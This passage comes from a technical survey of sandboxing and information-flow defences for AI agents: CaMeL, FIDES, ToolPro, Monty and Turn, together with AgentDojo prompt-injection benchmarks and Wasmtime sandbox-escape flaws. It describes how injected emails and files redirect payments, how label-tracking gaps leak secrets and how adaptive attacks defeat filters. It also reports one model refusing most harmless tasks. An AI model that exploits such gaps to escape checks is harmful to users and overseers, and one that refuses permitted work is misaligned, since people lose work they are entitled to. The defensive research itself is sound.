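Types help less here than in the Haskell system of the previous section. A program can define its own `Payee` class, put any account number in it and pass the result to `pay`. The host receives a read-only stand-in for that object, which doesn't prove that the account came from `find_payee`. But Monty lets the host wrap one of its own objects, choose what the program may do with it, and get the original back when the program returns it. A developer could have `find_payee` return a wrapped account and make `pay` reject everything else, so the wrapped account would work much like a capability.

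### ToolPro: one call for everything

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Endpoints*, run the virtual machine on the web service's server, whereas Monty usually runs next to the agent. In their system, ToolPro, the model writes a program in Rust and sends it to the service. The server rewrites it into a restricted form without threads, files or network connections, compiles it to WebAssembly and runs it. If that fails, the server tries to repair the program, up to a fixed number of times.

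The WebAssembly module can act on the service only through an imported function called `CALL`. The function takes the name of an operation, the data for it and a label, `READ` or `WRITE`. The server compares the label with its own record of what the operation does, so a program cannot pass off a write as a read.

ToolPro uses the labels to keep a corrected program from repeating completed writes. Suppose a program sends a payment and then crashes. Running a corrected version from the start could pay twice, so ToolPro logs the result of every completed `WRITE`. When the corrected program makes the same payment again, the server returns the logged result without contacting the bank. If the correction changes the amount or order of payments already made, ToolPro abandons the program and goes back to single tool calls.

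Liu and colleagues prove that ToolPro sends each completed `WRITE` at most once as long as repairs follow these rules. The proof covers only completed writes because ToolPro adds a log entry only when an answer arrives. If the bank sends the money and the connection fails before the answer arrives, the log contains nothing to replay. Only a unique reference that the bank itself checks would prevent a second payment.

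A program saves time only if the task is long enough. With N calls, separate tool calls require N trips across the network and N decisions by the model. A program requires one trip, plus the time to write and compile it. If R is the time for a network trip, D the time for a decision and B the time to build the program, then:

time saved ≈ (N − 1) × (R + D) − B

For a task with ten calls on a note-taking service, the model took 7.5 seconds to write the program and the server took 5.2 seconds to compile it. At those speeds, a program is faster than making the calls one at a time if each trip and decision together take more than about 1.4 seconds. ToolPro makes this estimate before each task and chooses the method it expects to be faster.

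The experiments used three open-source applications: a note-taking service, a database front end and a file store. The client was in Beijing and the main server in Sydney. In the baseline, the model chose each call after receiving the result of the last one. On the most realistic tasks, the results were:

| Tasks | Measure | Separate calls | ToolPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks with searches, branches and linked changes | Time | 30.2 s | 17.9 s |
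| | Accuracy | 60% | 93% |
| One task across several services | Time | 52.7 s | 24.5 s |
| | Accuracy | 20% | 80% |

On the last task, ToolPro also sent 96% less data from the client. Most results are averages of only five runs, so 20% and 80% probably mean one and four successes. In another test, with eight calls, which version was faster depended on the network delay. With a delay of 1 millisecond, a version of ToolPro that made separate calls took 14.5 seconds and the program version took 15.5. With a delay of 2 seconds, the version with separate calls took 30.5 seconds and the program version took 17.5.

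Running the WebAssembly module, including all the checks on `CALL`, took about 2.5 seconds of an 18-second task. The model took three times as long to write the program.

None of these experiments tested whether ToolPro can confine an agent. `CALL` can reach every operation the service offers the agent, and the server checks whether the label is correct but not whether the agent should make the change. When a program breaks the rules, ToolPro falls back to ordinary tool calls, which can perform the same operations. This fallback makes the system reliable, but an agent could still use it to delete every note, one call at a time.

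### Turn: passwords the program cannot read

*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) presents a new language, Turn, in which a developer rather than the model writes the program, and the program queries the model when it needs a judgement. Turn compiles to bytecode for a stack machine like the p-Machine, but the instruction set includes operations for agents. `Infer` sends a question to a model, `GrantIdentity` requests access to an outside service, and `Suspend` saves the whole program so that it can continue later.

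For `Infer`, the developer declares the form of the answer, such as an invoice with a supplier's name and an amount. The machine pauses the program, sends the question and checks the reply against that form. If the reply doesn't fit, the machine resends the question, by default up to three times, and then raises an error. By Kizito's theorem, any accepted answer has the declared fields and types. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the values are correct, so an amount of 1,440 euros would be accepted even if the correct amount were 144.

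The program can also read a confidence score for the model's answer and choose a safe default if the score is below some threshold. The model's provider supplies the score. If it doesn't, Turn uses 0.5, which carries no information about the answer.

`GrantIdentity` is more relevant to confinement. It gives the program a handle that stands for a password or access token. The program cannot turn the handle into text, save it in a data file or print it. When the program uses the handle in a web request, the host looks up the real token and adds it. An instruction from the model to print the program's passwords produces nothing useful, because they were never in the program's memory.

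Such a handle prevents the token from being copied but doesn't limit what the program can do with it. A program with a handle for the bank can still request the wrong payment. The invoice agent would need a narrower handle, or a host that checks each request as well as signing it.

Kizito's test suite is meant to check whether the tokens stay hidden even from a hostile program, but it has only four small tests for this. They check that printing a handle shows only the provider's name, that the program's memory holds only that name, that the machine treats handles as certain values, and that two handles share no data. All four passed, which shows that the ordinary route works as designed, but none runs a program that tries to get around it.

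Turn also lets a program run until it finishes or pauses itself. This makes its behaviour easier to predict, but stopping an endless loop would require a time limit from outside the scheduler.

### A program that the model executes

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) use the vocabulary of virtual machines for a different purpose, to get customer-service agents to follow written procedures, such as a bank's rules for issuing a credit card. Their compiler turns the rules into a program with functions, branches and return values. A stack machine tracks the current step and shows the model only the function it is working on, about 570 characters instead of roughly 10,000.

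But the model carries out the steps. It talks to the customer, calls the bank's tools, decides whether a condition holds and reports back to the stack machine. If it skips a check and issues the card anyway, the machine doesn't stop it, though the log shows the skipped check afterwards. Yu and colleagues describe their method as managing "attention, not permissions".

They had a reason for this choice. Customers change their minds, and evidence can arrive in several valid orders, so a machine that enforced one order would sometimes block a correct action. They tested the method on 125 banking tasks from an existing benchmark, 86 of which the agent should have refused. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly:

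| Model | Original rules in the prompt | Compiled program in the prompt | Program shown step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

DeepSeek's model refused correctly in all 86 cases when it was given the program step by step, and in about 69% under the original rules. The two weaker models did worse with the stack machine than without it. When prompted, they could identify their current step in a procedure, but in ordinary use they often kept checking after the task was done.

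A boundary shouldn't depend on the ability of what it confines. Monty refuses an unknown function whether a strong or a weak model wrote the program, but the machine tested here improved one model's behaviour and damaged another's. The perfect refusal score came from tests in which customers made ordinary requests, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to someone trying to talk it out of a rule. Yu and colleagues recommend that the tools enforce hard limits on irreversible actions.

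### Tests with a cooperative guest

Almost all the figures above come from programs written to complete a task, not to escape the sandbox, so a runtime can complete thousands of runs successfully and still have a serious security hole. The speed tests don't reveal such holes either, and a sandbox with a missing check would probably score slightly better on them.

Monty has had more adversarial testing than the others. Pydantic offered bounties for escapes and reports that someone broke out of an early version within 48 hours in April 2026. Nobody escaped in the second round, which ended in August. These results are useful evidence about the interpreter, but they don't cover the host functions that each developer adds.

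Results for Monty also apply only where Monty is running the code. Its software for remote connections can link an application to any worker that follows the same protocol. Pydantic warns that such a worker may be ordinary Python with full access to the computer it runs on, in which case the surrounding container or virtual machine is the only protection. The developer's code would look almost the same whether the worker ran Monty or ordinary Python.

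Some developers run one virtual machine inside another. Willison ran Monty this way in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (2026), and in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (2026) he did the same with MicroPython, a small version of Python, for an agent that works with databases. A program that escaped the Python interpreter would then still be inside a WebAssembly module. The second layer does not stop a wrong payment, because the payment passes through both layers as a permitted call.

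### When one host call is a shell

A restricted instruction set limits an agent only if the host calls are restricted too. Suppose a developer adds a function called `run_shell`, which passes any text to the computer's command line. Every action still goes through a host call, and the interpreter still checks every instruction, but it doesn't examine the text, which is a program in another language. Regardless of what Monty leaves out, the agent can delete files, start programs and open network connections. The p-Machine's `NAT` instruction, which switched to machine code, had much the same effect.

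In the previous section, a `pay` call limited to eight suppliers and whole amounts up to 200 euros had a ceiling of 10.6 bits. A command of 100 printable characters has 95¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 657 bits. Nobody can review that many commands in advance, and a small change to a harmless one can make it destructive.

Less obvious cases are more common than an outright shell. In one of Pydantic's examples, an agent collects prices from websites, and the developer supplies a function `open_page` that accepts a web address. The program has no network access of its own, but through this function it can visit any page the host can reach, and it can also send information out in the address. A function that accepts any database query raises the same problem for the data in that database.

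The number of host calls is therefore a poor measure of how much a guest can do. ToolPro has a single call that reaches a whole service, while a harness with thirty narrow calls might allow much less. A better measure is what the calls could do with the broadest arguments they permit. If the agent only needs to know which files have changed, the developer can supply a function that takes no arguments and returns a list of those files.

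Coding agents often can't work this way, because they need compilers, test programs and packages that nobody could list beforehand. Pydantic recommends a container or a full virtual machine for them. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes three prototypes that run every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi inside a Linux sandbox limited to chosen folders and network hosts. One prototype uses WebAssembly, so a bytecode machine can also run underneath the shell instead of above it.

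In that position, the machine's rules cover folders and network addresses. They can keep an agent away from the user's photographs, but they are no better for checking payments than a monitor at the outer edge of a harness. A harness can leave the bank off the list of allowed addresses and keep `pay` as a separate host call with its own checks and password, while the agent uses the shell freely for its files.

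## Experiments with interpreters that track where data came from

A list of permitted calls can allow `pay(account, amount)` and cap the amount, but it cannot distinguish City Electric's account number from one that a stranger put in an email, because both are strings of the same form. The host needs a record of where the string came from, which an interpreter can keep because it already handles every value in the program. In tests, interpreters that do this stop nearly all prompt injections, but they also keep agents from completing many ordinary tasks.

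### How labels work

A label usually has two parts, a list of everyone who may have influenced a value and a list of everyone who may read it. When the interpreter computes a new value from two old ones, it also combines their labels. Anyone who influenced either input may have influenced the result, but a person may read the result only if they may read both inputs. If W(x) is the set of possible writers of x and R(x) the set of permitted readers, a value z made from x and y gets:

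W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y) and R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

For example, suppose the user and the bank may read a bank statement, and the user and City Electric may read an invoice. Only the user may then read a note that draws on both. On a stack machine like the p-Machine, the "add" instruction would replace two labelled numbers with their sum, which would carry the combined label.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic rules that the host can check before a call. The first allows a call with serious consequences only if nobody untrusted influenced it. The second allows a call that sends information only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule does not stop a prompt injection by itself, but it limits what an injection can reveal.

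A language model makes this harder, because nobody can reliably say which part of a prompt affected the answer. The safe choice is to give the answer the combined label of the whole prompt. Once an ordinary agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it proposes counts as influenced by that stranger. When Costa and colleagues applied this rule to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. A usable system therefore has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

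### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its parts:

- The planning model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. It never reads what the tools return.
- The reading model extracts facts from untrusted text when the program asks it to. It has no tools.
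- A custom interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call it runs a policy, which is a Python function that accepts or refuses the call.

In earlier sections, the invoice agent read the mail first and then wrote the program that contained `pay`. CaMeL has to write everything in advance. Suppose the user asks it to pay the latest invoice from City Electric, and the planning model writes this program, in which `ask_reader` passes a question and a text to the reading model:

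```python
mail = read_mail(sender="City Electric")
amount = ask_reader("What is the amount due?", mail, int)
account = find_payee("City Electric")
pay(account, amount)
```

The interpreter would attach these labels:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `"City Electric"` | the user | anyone |
| `mail` | the email's sender | the user, City Electric |
| `amount` | the user, the email's sender | the user, City Electric |
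| `account` | the user, the directory | anyone |

A sensible policy for `pay` might require that the account come only from the user and the directory, that an amount taken from an email not exceed 200 euros, and that the recipient be allowed to read the amount. This payment meets all three conditions. If the email says that City Electric has a new account, that has no effect, because no step of the program reads an account number from the email. An injection could make the reading model return 190 instead of 144, which the policy would allow, but the injection could not add a call or change the recipient.

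Now suppose the user asks the agent only to pay "the electricity invoice in my inbox". The program must get the supplier's name from the email to look up the account, so the account's label includes the email's sender. The policy then blocks the payment even if the invoice is genuine. The label correctly records who could have influenced the choice of account, but not whether anyone abused that influence. The host can ask the user to approve the payment, or the developer can loosen the policy and accept the risk.

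### What happened on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a Slack chat and a travel service. Its attacks are prompt injections in the data that the tools return. After each run, software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched off and on. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran everything three times, although some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish:

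| Policies | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Most of the protection came from writing the program in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack depended on a tool call or file that the program for the user's task would never contain. The policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but they also reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The size of that reduction is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, which gives the 37.5% completion rate a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

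For each model, one successful attack came from a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the program could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. The program was fixed before the agent read the file, but it amounted to an interpreter for the file's contents. A host call that accepts any shell command has the same problem.

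Other groups report similar results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL resisted all 629 attacks in the full benchmark but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues used 57 tasks from three of the settings and found that CaMeL lowered the number completed from 51 to 22 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 40 to 23 with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Haiku, nearly all of the loss was in Slack, where completed tasks fell from 20 of 21 to 5.

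All three groups were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so they had less reason to tune it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, reports smaller losses with no policies set. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planning models seem to recover part of the loss, but they can't complete tasks that a policy forbids. That may be why CaMeL completed the same number of banking tasks, 18 of 48, with each of those two models when its policies were on.

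CaMeL also needs more preparation. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out its structure, but CaMeL's program has to process that output before the planning model has seen an example. Developers therefore have to document the exact format of everything each tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest task, done once for each set of tools.

### Gaps in the tracking

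A system that labels values has to label all of them correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several places where CaMeL does not. One involves conditional changes, a source of error known since the 1970s. If a program changes a variable only when the user's balance is above some limit, the variable reveals something about the balance even when it stays unchanged. CaMeL updates the label only when the change happens, so an unchanged variable still counts as public even though its value depends on a secret.

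Another gap is in the ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter, which prompts the planning model for a new program when one fails and doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret. CaMeL's designers acknowledged the problem and censor the error messages to reduce it, but this gives no formal guarantee. CaMeL also treats some text as trusted even after a program has inserted an untrusted value into it.

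Garby and colleagues' language, LLMbda, carries labels through every rule of evaluation. They proved in Lean, a program that checks proofs, that it satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof covers agents that generate and run code, and it applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model. It assumes that the developer labels each source correctly. CaMeL has no such proof, and its designers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work.

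Labels can also be lost when one agent sends a message to another. If an agent that reads mail copies text from an email into its request to a payment agent, the payment agent receives that text as its user's request, and its planning model treats it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that each ran CaMeL correctly. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. When they required agents to send instructions and data separately, with the labels attached to the data, none of the 949 attacks on each of the five models succeeded.

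### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the model has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or send it to a separate model that has no tools. The model can also read the contents, but this lowers the trust level of everything it does afterwards, so the policy may block later calls.

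A label can also record how much information an answer contains. If the invoice agent needs to know only whether a bill is due, the separate model can be limited to "yes" or "no". An attacker can then influence only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy could let the agent continue. The limit of log₂ n bits from the section on theory applies here to incoming information instead of outgoing information. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

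The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Under the same policies, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's on average, and 16 points higher with o1, a model trained to reason at length. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allowed most calls anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. The policy check therefore provides the security, and hiding data mainly helps the agent complete its tasks.

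The perfect score depends on how the researchers assigned the labels: they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline, but someone running a real agent doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may learn something from its decisions. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every public action after the agent has read anything private.

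### Letting some untrusted data through

Garby and colleagues tried a different way to recover lost tasks. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program in a simulated bank, where every reply is harmless, and revises it until it works. It then runs the program on the real accounts. This avoids CaMeL's unlabelled retry loop. The program can also contain endorsements, which are explicit statements that a particular untrusted value may be treated as trusted. The model writes them before it reads any outside data, and anyone auditing the program can find them.

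Randori completed 36 of 48 ordinary banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison somewhat favours Randori because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Removing endorsements lowered Randori's score with Qwen3.7-plus from 36 to 30. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both with the same task and attack. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

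Labels can't resolve this case, because the label correctly showed that the payment details came from the file, and the user had asked the agent to use them. Removing the endorsement blocks the genuine bill as well as the forged one. The same case produced one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation, and its designers treated it as outside what the system is meant to prevent.

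### Programs fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL and Randori belong to a family of designs that fix the program before the agent reads untrusted content. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) call this approach compile-and-execute in *Position* and argue that web agents should use it by default. A web page can mix a seller's text with reviews and advertisements, and an ordinary agent reads all of it just before choosing its next click.

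Their main obstacle is that a click at the same place on the screen might open a product on one page and buy it on another, so its effect can't be predicted when the program is written in advance. Piet and colleagues want websites to offer named operations with documented inputs and effects instead. They examined the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged that every one could be written as a program in advance, 81% of them without any model reading text during the run. But they did not build or test an agent, and their analysis assumes that each site has complete and trustworthy operations, which most websites do not offer.

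A fixed program can still make choices that its author foresaw, such as paying an invoice only if one has arrived. It cannot handle a request to do everything on a to-do list, because the list determines which actions are needed. Piet and colleagues also exclude open-ended exploration and tasks that involve sites without a trustworthy interface. Costa and colleagues counted the AgentDojo tasks in which the right sequence of calls depends on what the tools return: about 5% of workspace tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but over 40% of banking and Slack tasks.

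A task that looks predictable may still turn up something unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's programs failed most often because they could not respond to what they found. In some runs, a tool had no data for the requested machine or date and returned data for a similar one, and the program continued unchanged. Similarly, an invoice program could pay the wrong company if the directory returned the closest match to a misspelt name.

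Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend letting an agent make a new plan when the old one fails. This restores flexibility, but a planner that reads the results of the failed plan is exposed to any instructions in them. They also warn that a fixed plan does not protect the data that passes through it. An agent that summarises a web page and emails the summary to a manager can follow its plan exactly and still deliver an attacker's text.

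Whether tracking saves or costs money depends a good deal on the design. Planning in advance can save money, because the expensive model may need to run only once. FIDES, which its designers have not optimised, adds calls to a separate model, and these take time and tokens.

### Policies and approvals

Java developers mostly declined to write detailed permissions, and there is little reason to expect people who set up agents to be more willing. CaMeL needs a policy for each sensitive tool, and the policy has to anticipate legitimate uses as well as attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's Python subset also makes programs hard to analyse in advance, and proposes a dedicated language instead. That could catch more mistakes, but someone would still have to decide whether it is ever acceptable to use an account number from an email.

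A few general rules can cover many tasks. FIDES, for example, used only three kinds of policy for all of AgentDojo. Such rules are easy to write because they ignore the details of each task, but for the same reason they refuse so many legitimate requests. A bank could probably write better rules for its own payment service, since it knows which transfers are normal, but an individual with a dozen connected tools is much less likely to do so.

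When a policy refuses a call, the system can ask the user, but too many questions would recreate the problem with Claude Code, whose users approved almost everything. Labels might help by limiting the questions to calls that break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, a planner that also considers the policies when it chooses its steps. Such an agent could avoid a question by looking up City Electric in the directory instead of copying the account number from an email. On AgentDojo and another benchmark, Prudentia completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without considering them in advance.

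Del Rosario and colleagues would have a person approve every critical or irreversible action, including financial transactions. Under that rule, labels would not reduce the number of questions about payments, but they could make each question easier to judge by showing where the data came from. For example, the person might be asked, "Pay 144 euros to an account number from an email by an unknown sender?" The answer should apply only to that exact payment, as Dongol's verdicts on approvals suggest.

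### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. Ma and colleagues tested this with a program that rewrites an attack up to six times, with only the success rate of each attempt as feedback. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Dongol cites another group that defeated twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks.

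CaMeL resisted attacks much better. In Ma and colleagues' tests, neither fixed nor rewritten attacks succeeded against it in banking or Slack, and about 5% succeeded in travel with the worst-affected model. Some of those may be scoring errors, since CaMeL's original evaluation counted a travel case as an attack when the agent had merely quoted a hostile review. CaMeL's resistance makes sense because making an email more persuasive doesn't change its label. DRIFT, which partly relies on a model to judge whether text is suspicious, was more vulnerable. Rewriting the attacks raised their success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini.

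Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. On an undefended agent with GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to find details, such as the amount to pay on a bill in a file, and 87.5% when outside content determined the action itself. A benchmark's average therefore depends on its mix of tasks, and someone who mostly delegates errands to an agent may face a higher risk than the average suggests.

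Strong models now make these tests less informative. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so CaMeL could not improve on its result. They warn that this result may reflect the age of the benchmark's attacks, since a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model it tested. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks even without an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the simulated setting with security testing. If so, its score is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real office.

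A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Garby and colleagues calculate that resisting 141 of 141 attacks, drawn from 47 distinct combinations, is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as about 92%. That calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but no attack in these experiments was designed to exploit a missing label. With its policies on, CaMeL stopped every attack in Garby and colleagues' own runs despite the gaps in its label tracking. They found those gaps by studying how the interpreter handles labels, and a higher score on AgentDojo would not have revealed them.

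## Flaws found in interpreters and runtimes in use

Labels, types and narrow host calls do not protect anything if the guest can escape the runtime that enforces them. In 2026 the maintainers of Wasmtime, one of the most widely used WebAssembly runtimes outside browsers, fixed at least five critical flaws in the compilers that turn WebAssembly into machine code.

### The Wasmtime flaws of October 2026

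The Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and universities that maintains Wasmtime, published advisories for two of these flaws on 19 October and rated each 9.9 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) traces both to Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler.

The first flaw made Cranelift confuse one value with another. A compiler numbers the intermediate results in a function so that later steps can refer to them. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), a copy of the public record, these numbers could silently overflow when the function was very large or specially built. Cranelift then referred to the wrong result and produced faulty machine code on any type of processor. Someone who controlled the function might have been able to use this to escape the sandbox.

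The second flaw existed only on ARM64, a family of processors common in phones and servers. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026) describes machine code that jumped to the wrong place, which could let a guest run code outside the sandbox. WebAssembly has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary place, but machine code does, so a translation mistake can let the guest do something that WebAssembly doesn't allow.

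An attacker could use either flaw only by getting a vulnerable copy of Wasmtime to compile a module that the attacker controlled. The risk was therefore highest for services that run other people's code, such as the cloud company Fastly. A harness that compiles programs a model has just written faces much the same risk. The advisories name no affected service, and the maintainers had reported no attacks by 26 October.

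Operators had to install a new version to fix the flaws, but only four series still received fixes. Support for the long-term 24 series had ended in August. Version 43.0.0, available in April, did not have the first flaw, but the long-term 36 series had it until October. ARM64 users who had updated in April to close an earlier escape still had the second flaw.

On 4 December, OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) listed another critical flaw, again involving jumps, that affected every version with October's repairs. By then the 36 series had had 17 further releases in eight months, going from 36.0.7 in April to 36.0.24. Some of these may not have fixed security flaws, but anyone who uses Wasmtime as a boundary has to be ready to update often.

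### A claim of permanent confinement

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a system for financial agents in which a trade goes ahead only if the proof checker Lean confirms that it obeys the firm's rules. A language model translates those rules into Lean. Rashie accepts that an attacker might trick this model into producing a bad translation, and runs the agent's tools and the checker in WebAssembly as a further defence. Rashie claims that even after such an attack, execution "remains permanently trapped within the WASM sandbox".

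Rashie reports no test of this claim and supports it with a blog post comparing sandboxes. The paper also calls it mathematically impossible to hijack a WebAssembly program's flow of control. This is partly right about the language, since several of the proofs described earlier establish similar properties. But a firm would run a particular runtime, and October's ARM64 flaw was an error in this area. *AndroWasm* (2026) had already pointed out that compiler bugs can undermine the guarantees in practice even when the language's rules are sound, citing a 2023 flaw in Wasmtime's code generator.

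Rashie rejects Docker containers because they share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. This criticism is fair, but a WebAssembly runtime is usually an ordinary process on the same kernel. Code that escapes from the runtime can attack the kernel too, unless the operator has added another barrier.

### What studies of runtime bugs found

In *Characterizing and Detecting WebAssembly Runtime Bugs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) examined 903 reports about three runtimes, collected in May 2022. They removed reports such as installation problems and unresolved issues, which left 311 bugs: 179 in Wasmer, 94 in Wasmtime and 38 in WAMR, a runtime for small devices. They sorted the bugs into 31 categories.

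The translation to machine code had 119 bugs, or 38%, the largest share they report for any component. In about a sixth of these, the compiler failed to produce any code. Others involved misuse of the processor's registers, or faults that appeared only on one operating system or type of processor. The researchers then built a tool that looks for similar patterns, and it found 53 new bugs in five runtimes. Developers had confirmed 14 of them when the paper appeared.

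*WRTester* (2023) generates WebAssembly programs, runs each one on several runtimes and compares the results. When one runtime disagrees with the others, it probably contains a mistake. Most of the confirmed bugs were wrongly implemented instructions, and some were faulty boundary checks or number conversions. The method doesn't require anyone to specify the correct results in advance, but it can't detect a mistake that all the runtimes share.

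Errors can also arise earlier, when a compiler turns C or Rust into WebAssembly. *Issues and Their Causes in WebAssembly Applications* (2023) cites a study by Romano and colleagues of 1,054 bugs in such compilers. The resulting errors end up inside the guest, so they could make the invoice program request the wrong amount but would not let it read the host's memory.

Many of the bugs in these collections only crash a program or stop it from compiling, so the totals are a poor measure of how often a guest could escape.

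### Eleven flaws found with language models

Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) describes 12 advisories, the most the project had ever published at once and three times as many as in all of 2025. A user found one of the flaws during ordinary work. The Wasmtime team found the other 11 in a three-week search with language-model agents, which read the code for likely mistakes and then tried to reproduce each one.

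| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws | Most serious consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, a newer compiler | 4 | Access to memory outside the sandbox (critical) |
| Cranelift | 2 | Access to memory outside the sandbox on ARM64 (critical) |
| Passing text between modules | 3 | Reading or writing outside the permitted memory, or a crash |
| Other runtime code | 2 | A crash of the host, or data left over from another guest |

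Wasmtime already had unusually strong checks. Researchers had formally verified the rules by which Cranelift chooses machine instructions, but nobody had updated their model to include changes made in version 32, so the proof did not cover the compiler people were running. When the team updated the model, the verifier detected the same ARM64 error that the language models had found.

Fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures, also had gaps. It tested the passing of text between modules with only valid text, and the team thinks invalid text could have exposed all three flaws there. No continuous fuzzing ran on ARM64, because the free Google service that Wasmtime relies on doesn't offer those processors. The team now plans to check the formal model after every change to the rules, and to require a language-model search before giving any new feature the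 highest level of support.

The search found less after the first week and no new security flaws after the second, but some remained. Version 36.0.7, released that day with the repairs, still contained October's two flaws and December's one. All three were in the compilers, where the team had concentrated its search.

The number of advisories depends on how hard people have looked as well as on how many flaws there are. April's jump probably came more from better searching than from worse code, since some of the flaws were old. A runtime with no advisories might be sound, or nobody might have searched it. Attackers can search too, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

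A flaw's severity rating also doesn't show how many hosts are exposed. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the advisory for April's critical Cranelift flaw, hosts were unaffected if their defences against Spectre, a processor weakness, were switched on. Wasmtime switches these defences on by default, so many ARM64 hosts were never exposed.

### Interpreting instead of compiling

A plain interpreter reads the guest's instructions as data and never compiles them to machine code, so it cannot have flaws like October's. The interpreter's developers write the memory check once, whereas a compiler has to produce a correct check for each access and each type of processor. The interpreter is itself a compiled program, but an attacker does not choose the code that compiler translates, whereas an attacker does supply the compiler's input when a runtime compiles the guest.

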